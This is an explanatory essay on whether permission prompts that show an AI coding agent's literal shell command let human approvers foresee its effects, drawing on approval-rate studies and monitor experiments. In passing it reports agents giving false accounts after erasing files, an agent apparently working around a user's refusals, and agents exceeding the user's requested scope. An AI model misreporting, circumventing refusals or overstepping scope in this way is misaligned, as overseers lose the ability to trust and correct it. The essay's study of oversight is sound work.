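# Does Showing an Approver the Command Let Them Foresee Its Consequences?

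## What is a person asked to decide when an agent wants to run a command?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, editing them, running programs or sending messages. The model only produces text, and other software carries out the actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey said they used agents, rising to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

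*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent works. The model emits a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file". A program called the harness carries out the call on the user's machine and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds. Most tools do one fixed thing, like reading or writing a file, but the shell tool runs arbitrary commands. A shell is a program that takes a line of text, such as `ls` (list the files here) or `rm notes.txt` (delete this file), and runs the program it names. With a shell, an agent can do most of what its user could do at the keyboard, with the same privileges.

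Many harnesses therefore stop before running a command and show the user a permission prompt, a message that displays the proposed action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found that four relied on such prompts at least some of the time. The user usually decides on one command or call at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this in most of the 15 production systems it compared on this point. For a shell command, the prompt normally shows the literal text. The question is whether a person who sees that text can foresee what the command will do.

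### One prompt, from proposal to execution

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, reproduces a typical prompt. Suppose a developer has asked the agent to correct a date format on a web page. The agent edits a file, then proposes to run the project's tests. It presents the command `npm test` (npm is a tool for managing JavaScript projects) with the short description "Run the test suite".

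Before running a command, the harness checks it against the user's saved rules, first those that forbid commands, then those that require asking, then those that allow. It also has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, that it normally runs without asking. `npm test` is not on that list, and this developer has saved no rule for it, so the agent waits while a message titled "Bash command" appears (Bash is a common shell). The message contains the description, the command, a notice that the command requires approval, and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

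If the developer picks yes, the shell runs the command, the output goes back to the model and the agent carries on. If they pick no and type a comment, the model receives it as the reason and the agent keeps working. A no without a comment ends the agent's turn. Developers may not realize that "Don't ask again" makes the harness save a rule for all future sessions in that code repository, which approves runs that nobody has proposed yet.

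The approver need not be a person. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic has made this the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, limits what it asks about in a different way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can technically touch, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. In the usual setup, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working directory without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The products therefore differ in which commands reach a person, but the decision that person faces is much the same.

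### Three judgements in one click

To approve a command on good grounds, a person must judge what exactly will run, what it will change given the current state, and whether the user wants that change. "State" means everything besides the command's text that affects the result, including files, data, settings, credentials, the current directory and remote services.

The command `rm -r drafts` deletes a folder called "drafts" and everything in it. In the directory where someone keeps a newsletter, it might delete last month's superseded versions, but in the directory where the same person keeps a thesis, it might delete the only copies of three chapters. Whether the user wants the folder deleted depends on what they asked the agent to do, which isn't recorded in either directory. A user who asked the agent to clear out old newsletter drafts would want the deletion, but one who asked it to fix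 a typo in the newsletter would not, even though the same files would be lost.

Researchers describe the approver's decision in slightly different ways. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, ask the developer to weigh what an operation will lead to and whether it belongs to the job the agent was given. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, combine the two into one question about which security-relevant effects a command will have on the current workspace and whether those effects fall within the user's request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, add the agent's earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the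 recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows. To catch this, the approver has to know what the user allowed, what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues hold that conventional prompts cover the pending action only partially, and cover neither what the user allowed nor the earlier steps. This criticism is slightly too harsh when the user typed the request a minute ago and still remembers it, but it is fairer after two hundred rounds.

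The dependence is easier to keep in view as a function:

E = f(c, k, s)

Here E is the effect, c the text of the command, k the code that the command invokes, and s the state at the moment it runs. (Code on disk is strictly part of the state. It gets its own letter because it is so easy to forget.)

- **The command, c.** `rm notes.txt` and `rm notes-old.txt` delete different files, and the approver can see the difference.
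- **The code, k.** `npm test` contains no tests. The npm program looks in the project's settings file for an entry named "test" and runs whatever it finds there. Wu, Chen and colleagues give a case with more at stake. A user asks an agent to remove build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The meaning of "clean" comes from a file called the Makefile. In one workspace it deletes only the `build` folder, which the next step regenerates, and in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history.
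- **The state, s.** This is the `drafts` folder again, with the addition that the state which counts is the one at execution. `rm *.tmp` deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp". An approver may look at noon, find two such files and click yes at five past. If another program has saved a third in the meantime, three files go.

A command can also have an effect without changing anything on the disk. For example, printing a password file to the screen gives the agent the password.

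A prompt that shows only the command gives the approver c, but they must rely on their own knowledge for k and s. Often that is enough. `mkdir reports` does little more than create a folder almost anywhere it runs, and a developer who wrote the Makefile this morning knows what `make clean` will remove. An approver who has never seen that Makefile may learn almost nothing from the same command.

### Three ways to approve the wrong thing

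Some approvers do not read the requests they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even if most of the commands are harmless, a rate that high suggests that users do not read every prompt closely. When Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably overstate how carefully people read. The remedy is to show fewer prompts, by confining routine commands to a sandbox or settling them by rule, so that prompts are rare enough to be worth reading.

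Other approvers read the command but do not understand it. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt that followed a request to replace the word "hello" in a file. The user had to approve a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the substitution and then searched the file for the result. Anyone fluent in shell scripting could have worked out from the screen that the script would change only one word, but many users are not fluent. Translating the command helps these users, for instance by splitting the line into steps or marking the part that writes to a file.

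Sometimes an approver cannot tell from a command's text what it will do, however careful or expert they are. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The approver also needs information such as the contents of the script, a look at the directory, or some account of what the command would do.

A simple way to tell these cases apart is to give an expert the command text, nothing else, and plenty of time. If the expert can foresee the effect, the approver's problem was attention or understanding. Otherwise, the text didn't contain enough information. A remedy for one of these failures does little for the others. A bigger warning above `python3 setup.py` draws attention to text that still doesn't show what the script will do. A plain-language gloss ("runs a Python script named setup.py") is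 accurate but doesn't describe the effect either. Even an excellent account of the consequences doesn't help someone who clicks yes without looking.

Older research on warnings distinguishes reading from understanding but accounts less well for an approver who could not have known what a command would do. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes the model that security researchers typically used, in which a person must notice a warning, comprehend it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it and then act on it. All five stages take place in the person who receives the warning. That makes sense when the warning's writer knew the hazard, but a harness that displays a shell command generally has no information about what the command will do.

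Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that the user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched the prompts off or otherwise let actions through automatically, without reading them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, a category that includes both dense one-line commands and opaque ones such as `python3 setup.py`. People mostly file such reports after something has gone wrong, so the counts show that these failures happen but give little indication of how often.

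The usual proposal for an approver who could not have known a command's effects is a preview, which is any account of those effects that arrives before they become final. The most familiar kind is the dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, without deleting them. A preview can also be a prediction, or an observation of what happened when the command ran in a copy. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there, and keeps or reverses the result once an approver has seen a report of the effects. In the formula's terms, a preview is meant to show the approver k and s as well as c.

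### The case for showing the literal command

The literal command is still worth showing because it is exact. If the harness runs precisely the string that the user approved (a guarantee known as binding), the shell receives the same characters the user saw. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because it had not escaped the tilde and the shell interprets a bare tilde as the home directory. "Delete the stray file named ~" would have described the agent's plan correctly but not the command. A reader who knew the convention could have seen the mistake in the command's text.

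Showing the command also means the approver does not have to rely on the agent's description of it. In the Claude Code prompt, "Run the test suite" is the agent's description and `npm test` is the actual command. One of Hossain and colleagues' design principles is to show the actual tool, file and recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them, not as the agent paraphrases them. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These reactions came afterwards, in cases that had already gone badly, so they do not measure how reliable an ordinary description is, but they are still a good reason not to show the description alone.

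Showing the approver the command takes little extra work because the harness already has the string. The harness doesn't have to copy, trace or wait for anything, and the method works equally well for commands that have no dry run.

Limited evidence suggests that seeing an action's exact arguments helps people reject unsafe proposals. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 20 people saw a conventional prompt with a short description of each action, and another 20 also saw the exact arguments. Those who saw only the description approved 66 of 120 unsafe proposals, compared with 52 of 120 for those who also saw the arguments. Approvals of harmless proposals were nearly the same (110 and 108 of 120). The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were small and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for this comparison. Even with the exact arguments, people still approved more than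 four in ten of the unsafe proposals.

A prompt can show both the command and a preview, so the dispute is over whether the command is enough by itself. That depends on how much the approver already knows about the code and the state, and on how much those two can change what the same command does.

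## What can be read from the text of a command, and what cannot?

An approver who knows `rm` can tell from `rm -r drafts` that the command will delete something called "drafts". But the text doesn't show anything that the shell or the program looks up after the command is approved. Coding agents freely write commands that set variables, redirect output to a file or combine several statements. *NL2Bash* (2018), a collection of Bash commands with English descriptions, excludes such commands because a reader needs the context to interpret them.

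### What the shell looks up after the click

A variable is a name that stands for a value, and a wildcard such as `*` stands for every matching file name. The shell replaces both before it starts the program. For example, `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` empties a build folder if `BUILD_DIR` holds the path `/home/ana/site/build`. If the variable is unset, the shell substitutes nothing, the path becomes `/*`, and `rm` starts deleting everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete. The command on the screen is the same in both cases. Writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` instead makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is unset or empty, and an expert can check the command for this safeguard.

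In *ShellVis*, Horowitz and Heer (2026) gave programmers a script with a similar bug. The script deletes the user folders listed in a text file, and the file contains a blank line. If a script joins each name to the path of the parent folder, a blank name produces the path of the parent folder itself. To foresee that, an approver would have to read the list as well as the script. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask, before they approve a command, whether its target is resolved or relies on a broad wildcard. That is a good question, but the approval prompt often doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

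Some commands mostly refer to code stored elsewhere. `pip install -r requirements.txt` downloads and installs the Python packages listed in `requirements.txt`, none of which appear in the command. It also installs any packages they depend on, and sometimes runs a package author's code during installation. If the file gives no version numbers, the result also depends on which versions are available online that day.

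The effects of other commands depend on the current branch, database or directory, which the text may not show. `git push --force` replaces the online copy of a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the local one, and under common settings it uses whichever branch the user is on. This is routine on a private branch, but on a shared one it can discard colleagues' work. `psql -c "DROP TABLE sessions"` deletes a table from a PostgreSQL database. The command doesn't include the database's address, so the program takes it from its settings, which may point to a test copy or to the live system. Class notes from Princeton University (2023) warn students that they can lose track of which directory they are in, and tell them to type `pwd` to find out. Unlike those students, an approver has to follow directory changes that an agent made.

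A command's main effect may also come later. `crontab jobs.txt` installs a schedule of jobs for the computer to run unattended. At first, it only replaces the existing schedule, including any jobs already on it. The new jobs run later, say, at three every morning, and their effects depend on what the scheduled scripts contain by then. Database triggers, which are pieces of code that run automatically when data changes, can also cause effects that the command doesn't show. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7` removes one row, but a trigger might remove that customer's invoices too. Running the deletion in a copy of the database would reveal the missing invoices at once, while running the `crontab` command in a copy would show only a new schedule. Perhaps for this reason, Wu, Chen and colleagues instruct the model that approves commands in Caper to consider separately what a command sets up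 for a later install, build, commit or startup.

Code can change between approval and execution, just as the list of `.tmp` files can. Suppose an approver reads `deploy.sh`, finds it harmless and approves the command that runs it. If a second agent rewrites the script after the approver reads it, the command runs code they have never seen. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Binding doesn't solve it if it guarantees only that the text of the command stays the same. The gap normally lasts seconds, but saved rules can extend it to months. A developer who chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` in March has also approved the run in June, after three months of edits to the settings file that defines "test". The agent may have made some of those edits.

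### One command, two Makefiles

In Wu, Chen and colleagues' example, an agent proposes `make clean && make` in two projects with different Makefiles. The program `make` looks in the Makefile for the entry "clean" and runs the lines beneath it. The `&&` means that the second `make` runs only if the first one succeeds. In their simplest form, the two Makefiles could contain these lines:

```
# harmless project
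clean:
	rm -rf build/

# harmful project
clean:
	rm -rf src/ .git/
```

In the harmful project, the developer can't restore the source code from the local history, because the `.git` folder that held that history is gone too. The second `make` then most likely fails because there is nothing left to build. By default, `make` prints each line as it runs it, so the developer finds out what happened, but too late to prevent it.

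Now suppose that an approver sees only the text, and meets each project once. Let p be the probability that they block the command. They see the same thing both times, so p is the same both times. They are right about the harmful run with probability p and right about the harmless run with probability 1 − p. Their expected accuracy on the pair is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

An approver who blocks everything scores one half, as does one who blocks nothing or one who tosses a coin. Care and expertise may change p, but they don't change the score, because p cancels out. The unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals that the approver allows) is 1 − p, and the false block rate (the share of harmless proposals that the approver refuses) is p. The two rates add up to 1, so a stricter approver allows fewer harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones.

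Harmful Makefiles are rare, which makes approving commands from their text seem more reliable than it is. If one `make clean` in a hundred is harmful, an approver who always says yes is right 99% of the time but prevents no harm.

The argument applies only when two commands have identical text. In general, wording is some evidence of risk, since `rm -rf` deserves more suspicion than `ls`. But the argument does describe how existing tools behave on identical pairs. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested five automatic approvers that decide from text, and each blocked harmful commands and identically worded harmless ones at rates within one percentage point of each other.

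### What it costs to beat a coin toss

To be right more than half the time, an approver needs information that differs between the two projects. Here the Makefile is enough, and reading it takes perhaps ten seconds. It takes longer in some of Wu, Chen and colleagues' test projects, where the Makefile calls a script that calls another script, and only the last one contains the harmful line. In others, the tool is a program compiled to machine code and its source is gone, so few approvers could learn anything by opening the file.

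If a long session included thirty such commands and each took a minute to look into, the approver would spend half an hour on them. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In their survey, 25.2% of respondents said they focus on a request's command or title, which is identical in the two projects. Another interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they had expected. Checking takes a lot of time even when everything is on the screen. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a study in which programmers who used Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

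A developer who already knows the project can foresee a command's effects much more quickly, because they did the reading earlier. But using agents may reduce this knowledge. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents reduced users' comprehension of their code, and that users who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood less than users who reviewed each file. The second finding compares people who chose to work in different ways, so it doesn't prove that reviewing files caused the better understanding. Still, a developer whose agent wrote the Makefile last week has less reason to know what "clean" does than one who wrote it by hand.

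### Actions that include their own effect

The problem is much smaller for some other actions. When an agent wants to edit a file, the harness can show a diff, a display of the lines that will go and the lines that will replace them:

```
- timeout = 30
+ timeout = 300
```

Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that a request to edit a file contains the change to be made. The approver can therefore tell how the file will differ without looking anything up. In the notation of the previous section, c contains nearly all of E.

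A diff doesn't contain quite everything the approver needs. The approver still has to know which program reads the timeout and whether five minutes is too long. An edit can also add code that does damage only when a later command runs it. If the agent had put `rm -rf src/ .git/` into the Makefile, the diff would have shown the harmful line, and the approver's best chance to catch it would have been then, before anyone proposed `make clean`. Even a reader who has all the information can fail to understand a diff of several hundred lines. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite research in which code reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they were reviewing.

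Developers seem to be more careful with code than with commands. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of the respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Skipping the text of a command that reveals nothing would be rational only if the approver then looked somewhere else.

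### Could a program work out the effect from the code?

No checker can reliably predict what every program will do, even if it reads the Makefile, the scripts and everything they call. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a given program will ever delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, deleting a file if the answer is "never deletes" and exiting without deleting anything if the answer is "deletes". Either answer is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

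Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936. Its best-known form concerns the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version, now known as Rice's theorem. He showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

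The theorems are less of an obstacle to approvals than they may seem, because they rule out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker can still handle ordinary programs, which include most Makefiles, and report when it can't decide. The approver's question is also narrower than the one the theorems address. Approvers want to know what a single run will do from a single starting state, and they can often find out by running the command in a copy with a time limit.

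Missing state is the more common obstacle. The approver of `make clean` made a mistake because they hadn't seen one line, in a file in the same folder, that any developer could have understood. Better code analysis wouldn't have helped with the unset variable or the `psql` command either. Without the value of `BUILD_DIR` or the address of the database, even a perfect analyser could only report that the effect depends on them.

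### How well people predict what short code does

Experiments on programmers suggest that approvers may not always understand the text they are able to read. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest patterns that make people misjudge what a program does, which they called atoms of confusion. They took 19 candidates from the winners of a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. For each one, they wrote pairs of tiny programs that did the same thing with and without the pattern, making 126 programs that averaged four lines. Each of 73 participants wrote down what 84 of them would print (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020, *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*). For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes when the pattern was present.

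The largest difference came from `printf("%d", 013)`, which prints 11 because C treats a number with a leading zero as base 8. According to the slides from a talk by Gopstein and colleagues, the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower than for `printf("%d", 11)`. The smallest confirmed difference was 10 points. Another snippet defines `M1` as `64 - 1` and prints `M1 * 2`. The result is 62, not the 126 a reader might well expect, because C pastes the text in literally and computes 64 − 1 × 2. A shell pastes in the value of a variable in much the same way. In a second experiment, 43 people traced four longer programs from the contest, and they were five times as likely to get the whole output right when the patterns had been removed.

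Because the patterns came from a contest for writing obscure code, the error rates don't indicate how often programmers misread ordinary code. But the patterns are common in real projects. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found one about every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects. Langhout and Aniche (*Atoms of Confusion in Java*, 2021) repeated the experiment in Java with 132 students. The students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make mistakes on 7 of the 14 patterns tested.

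Even a correct prediction is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked 14 programmers, nine of them professionals, to think aloud as they worked through eight snippets each, and some predicted the right output without understanding the code. An approver who predicts one command's effect without understanding it may well be wrong about the next.

Language models acting as approvers may have trouble in the same places as people. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier work in which programmers showed physiological signs of confusion at the points in code that were hardest for models to predict.

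Programmers got many of these snippets wrong even though all of them were self-contained, with no Makefile to open and no variable that might be unset. Showing an approver the script behind a command therefore makes it possible to predict what the command will do, but people will sometimes still get it wrong.

There is little evidence about shell commands in particular. Horowitz and Heer looked for formal studies of the difficulties of shell scripts and found none. The closest studies are old and mostly about writing commands. Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1990), in *Expertise in a Computer Operating System*, tested users of Unix, the system from which today's shells descend. Only the experts, who averaged five years of experience, could reliably produce commands that chain programs together or redirect their output, even though the others knew the component parts. In a follow-up with 22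 students, Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991), in *Action Planning*, gave hints after each wrong attempt. Hints about the individual parts helped the less expert students, but those students also needed to know the order of the parts. Reading a command is probably easier than writing one, but a reader also has to follow what each part passes to the next.

Experienced users don't seem to rely on reading alone. Horowitz and Heer's seven participants had one to twenty years of practice with shell scripts, and three of them said they put `echo` in front of a potentially destructive command before running it. For example, `echo rm *.tmp` prints the command with the file names filled in and deletes nothing. These users wanted to see which files would be deleted even though they knew what `*.tmp` meant.

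## Do people catch dangerous commands when they are shown them?

Experienced shell users put `echo` in front of a destructive command because they already suspect it, but someone who answers permission prompts all day first has to notice that a command is suspicious. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people notice dangerous commands when the danger is plain from the text.

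### One dangerous prompt in an ordinary session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

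Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
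| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Giving both the model and the testers a veto would have stopped 943 commands, six more than giving one to the model alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands seem to have been harder than others for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline is probably habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly. Researchers had already documented this for older computer warnings. But testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late prompts may have gone mostly to people who had never read them closely. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures,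 because even early in a session testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

### Did the testers fail to read, or fail to understand?

The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers mostly had the information they needed on the screen. Some may not have understood it, but that wouldn't explain why the refusal rate fell by more than two thirds over fifty prompts, since people don't forget what a command means in that time. The experiment can't rule out that others saw the danger and approved the commands anyway because nothing in the environment belonged to them.

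*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, compared with 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The two sets of commands differed, and the players had chosen a game about this problem and knew it contained threats, which made up about a third of the commands they saw. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people can recognise a blatantly destructive command when they expect to find one.

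This vigilance also led players to block many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, a common way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat they met, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the harmless commands. A developer this suspicious at work would have to refuse or investigate much of what the agent proposed.

The threat players missed most often in the game was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. Like `npm test`, it runs code from the project's settings file. Here, that code sent a report to an outside server. The game showed the code in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely, though some may have read it and mistaken the upload for ordinary reporting. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5% of the time,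 compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Showing approvers the code a command runs therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

If the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly weren't reading, a better description of the command may not help much.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic was arguing for its own product when it published this result. The article announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, and auto mode won the headline comparison. That comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless actions.

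Developers at work might do better or worse than the testers. They could lose their own files, which should make them more careful. But nobody is evaluating them, they have seen the same kind of prompt for months, and dangerous commands are probably much rarer than one per session. A replication on people's own projects, with a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, would answer this question better than another test in a special environment.

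Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode has missed a larger share of subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a small test in which the current reviewer missed 67% of the out-of-scope actions.

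### What users do with real prompts

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. The approval rate alone can't show whether they are paying attention, because if 97% of the commands were harmless and wanted, someone who judged every command correctly would also approve 97% of them.

Before starting a larger task, Claude Code can present a written plan and ask the user to accept it. Users reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic, so they don't approve everything the program shows them. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a revision. A command for a task the user has already agreed to gives them less to disagree with. Some of the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands must therefore come from this difference, even if users also read commands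 less carefully.

The commands that still prompt for approval should also be the more doubtful ones, because many users have exempted the commands they trust most. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have at some time switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Almost half of terminal users have written their own rules to allow certain shell commands, and many of these rules cover everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. These choices also mean that some of the least patient users no longer see prompts. The remaining users refuse 3% of the remaining commands, a smaller share than one would expect after this filtering.

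Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode and may have matched it to the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Still, some serious, unrequested actions did get past human approvers.

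### How much information an approval carries

Suppose that a colleague learns only that someone approved a command. How much safer should they now believe the command to be? That depends on how much more often approvers allow harmless commands than harmful ones. Let u be the unsafe approval rate and b the false block rate, so that 1 − b is the share of harmless commands that the approver allows. Their ratio is

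r = u / (1 − b)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. If r is 0, the approver never allows a harmful command, so an approval proves that the command is harmless. If r is 1, the approver allows harmful and harmless commands equally often, so an approval gives no information about whether the command is harmful. An approver who sees only `make clean && make` in the two projects with different Makefiles has u = 1 − p and b = p, so r is 1 however strict they are.

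By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmful by the approval rate for harmful commands divided by the rate for harmless ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the rate for harmful commands was 86.4%. The 97% approval rate from ordinary use can approximate the rate for harmless commands, since nearly all real prompts are presumably harmless. An approval therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89.

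Take 10,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Approved | 86 | 9,603 | 0.9% |
| Refused | 14 | 297 | 4.4% |

About 0.9% of approved commands are harmful, compared with 1% of all commands. Refusals are more informative, but still only 4.4% of refused commands are harmful. An approver who answers 10,000 prompts stops 14 harmful commands.

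Refusing a command may not prevent its effect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people in different settings. The testers may have approved more or fewer than 97% of harmless prompts, but this would change the ratio r only slightly, to 0.96 at 90% or 0.87 at 99%. The unsafe approval rate matters much more. If developers caught half of the dangerous commands in their own projects, r would be about 0.52, and an approval would cut the 1% risk roughly in half. Approvals could therefore be nearly worthless or moderately useful, depending mostly on how closely the testers resemble developers at work.

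A second measure, mutual information, takes account of refusals as well as approvals. It is the average amount by which seeing the approver's decision reduces uncertainty about whether the command is harmful. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from learning how a fair coin landed. For harmfulness H and decision A, the formula is

I(H; A) = Σ P(h, a) log₂ [P(h, a) / (P(h) P(a))]

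where the sum runs over the four combinations of harmful or harmless and approved or refused. When one command in a hundred is harmful, there is only about 0.081 bits of uncertainty to begin with, since a guess of "harmless" is nearly always right. A perfect approver's decisions would remove all of it. With the rates above, each decision supplies about 0.0015 bits, or less than 2% of the total.

Some experiments measured both rates on the same people, and their approvers did better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved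 40.3% of the overreach and 94.1% of the necessary actions. Hossain and colleagues also measured both rates in their experiment with 40 people, which compared short descriptions with exact arguments.

| Setting | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | r | A 1% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers and ordinary Claude Code use | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, description only | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 0.6% |
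| Hossain and colleagues, exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.4% |

At a 1% rate of harm, Yan's figures give about 0.015 bits per decision. This is ten times the amount in the first row but less than a fifth of what a perfect approver would provide.

The rows can't be used to rank the prompts, because the tasks, the harms and the share of bad actions differ. Yan counted an unrequested phone call to the airport as overreach, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. In Yan's simulated day, 7 in 18 actions were bad, compared with half in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. People who see something objectionable every few minutes have a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, which is probably closer to real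 work.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to them, and about a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. The survey relies on self-reports, and its respondents were not the testers in Anthropic's experiment, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But if 70% of approvers really paid close attention, one would expect them to catch far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

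Developers are more candid when asked about particular actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. These answers describe habits and don't show that users made mistakes, since approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it is often sensible.

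Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely than the other developers to often approve some type of action without reading it (61% versus 67%), and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code and approving commands seem to be separate habits.

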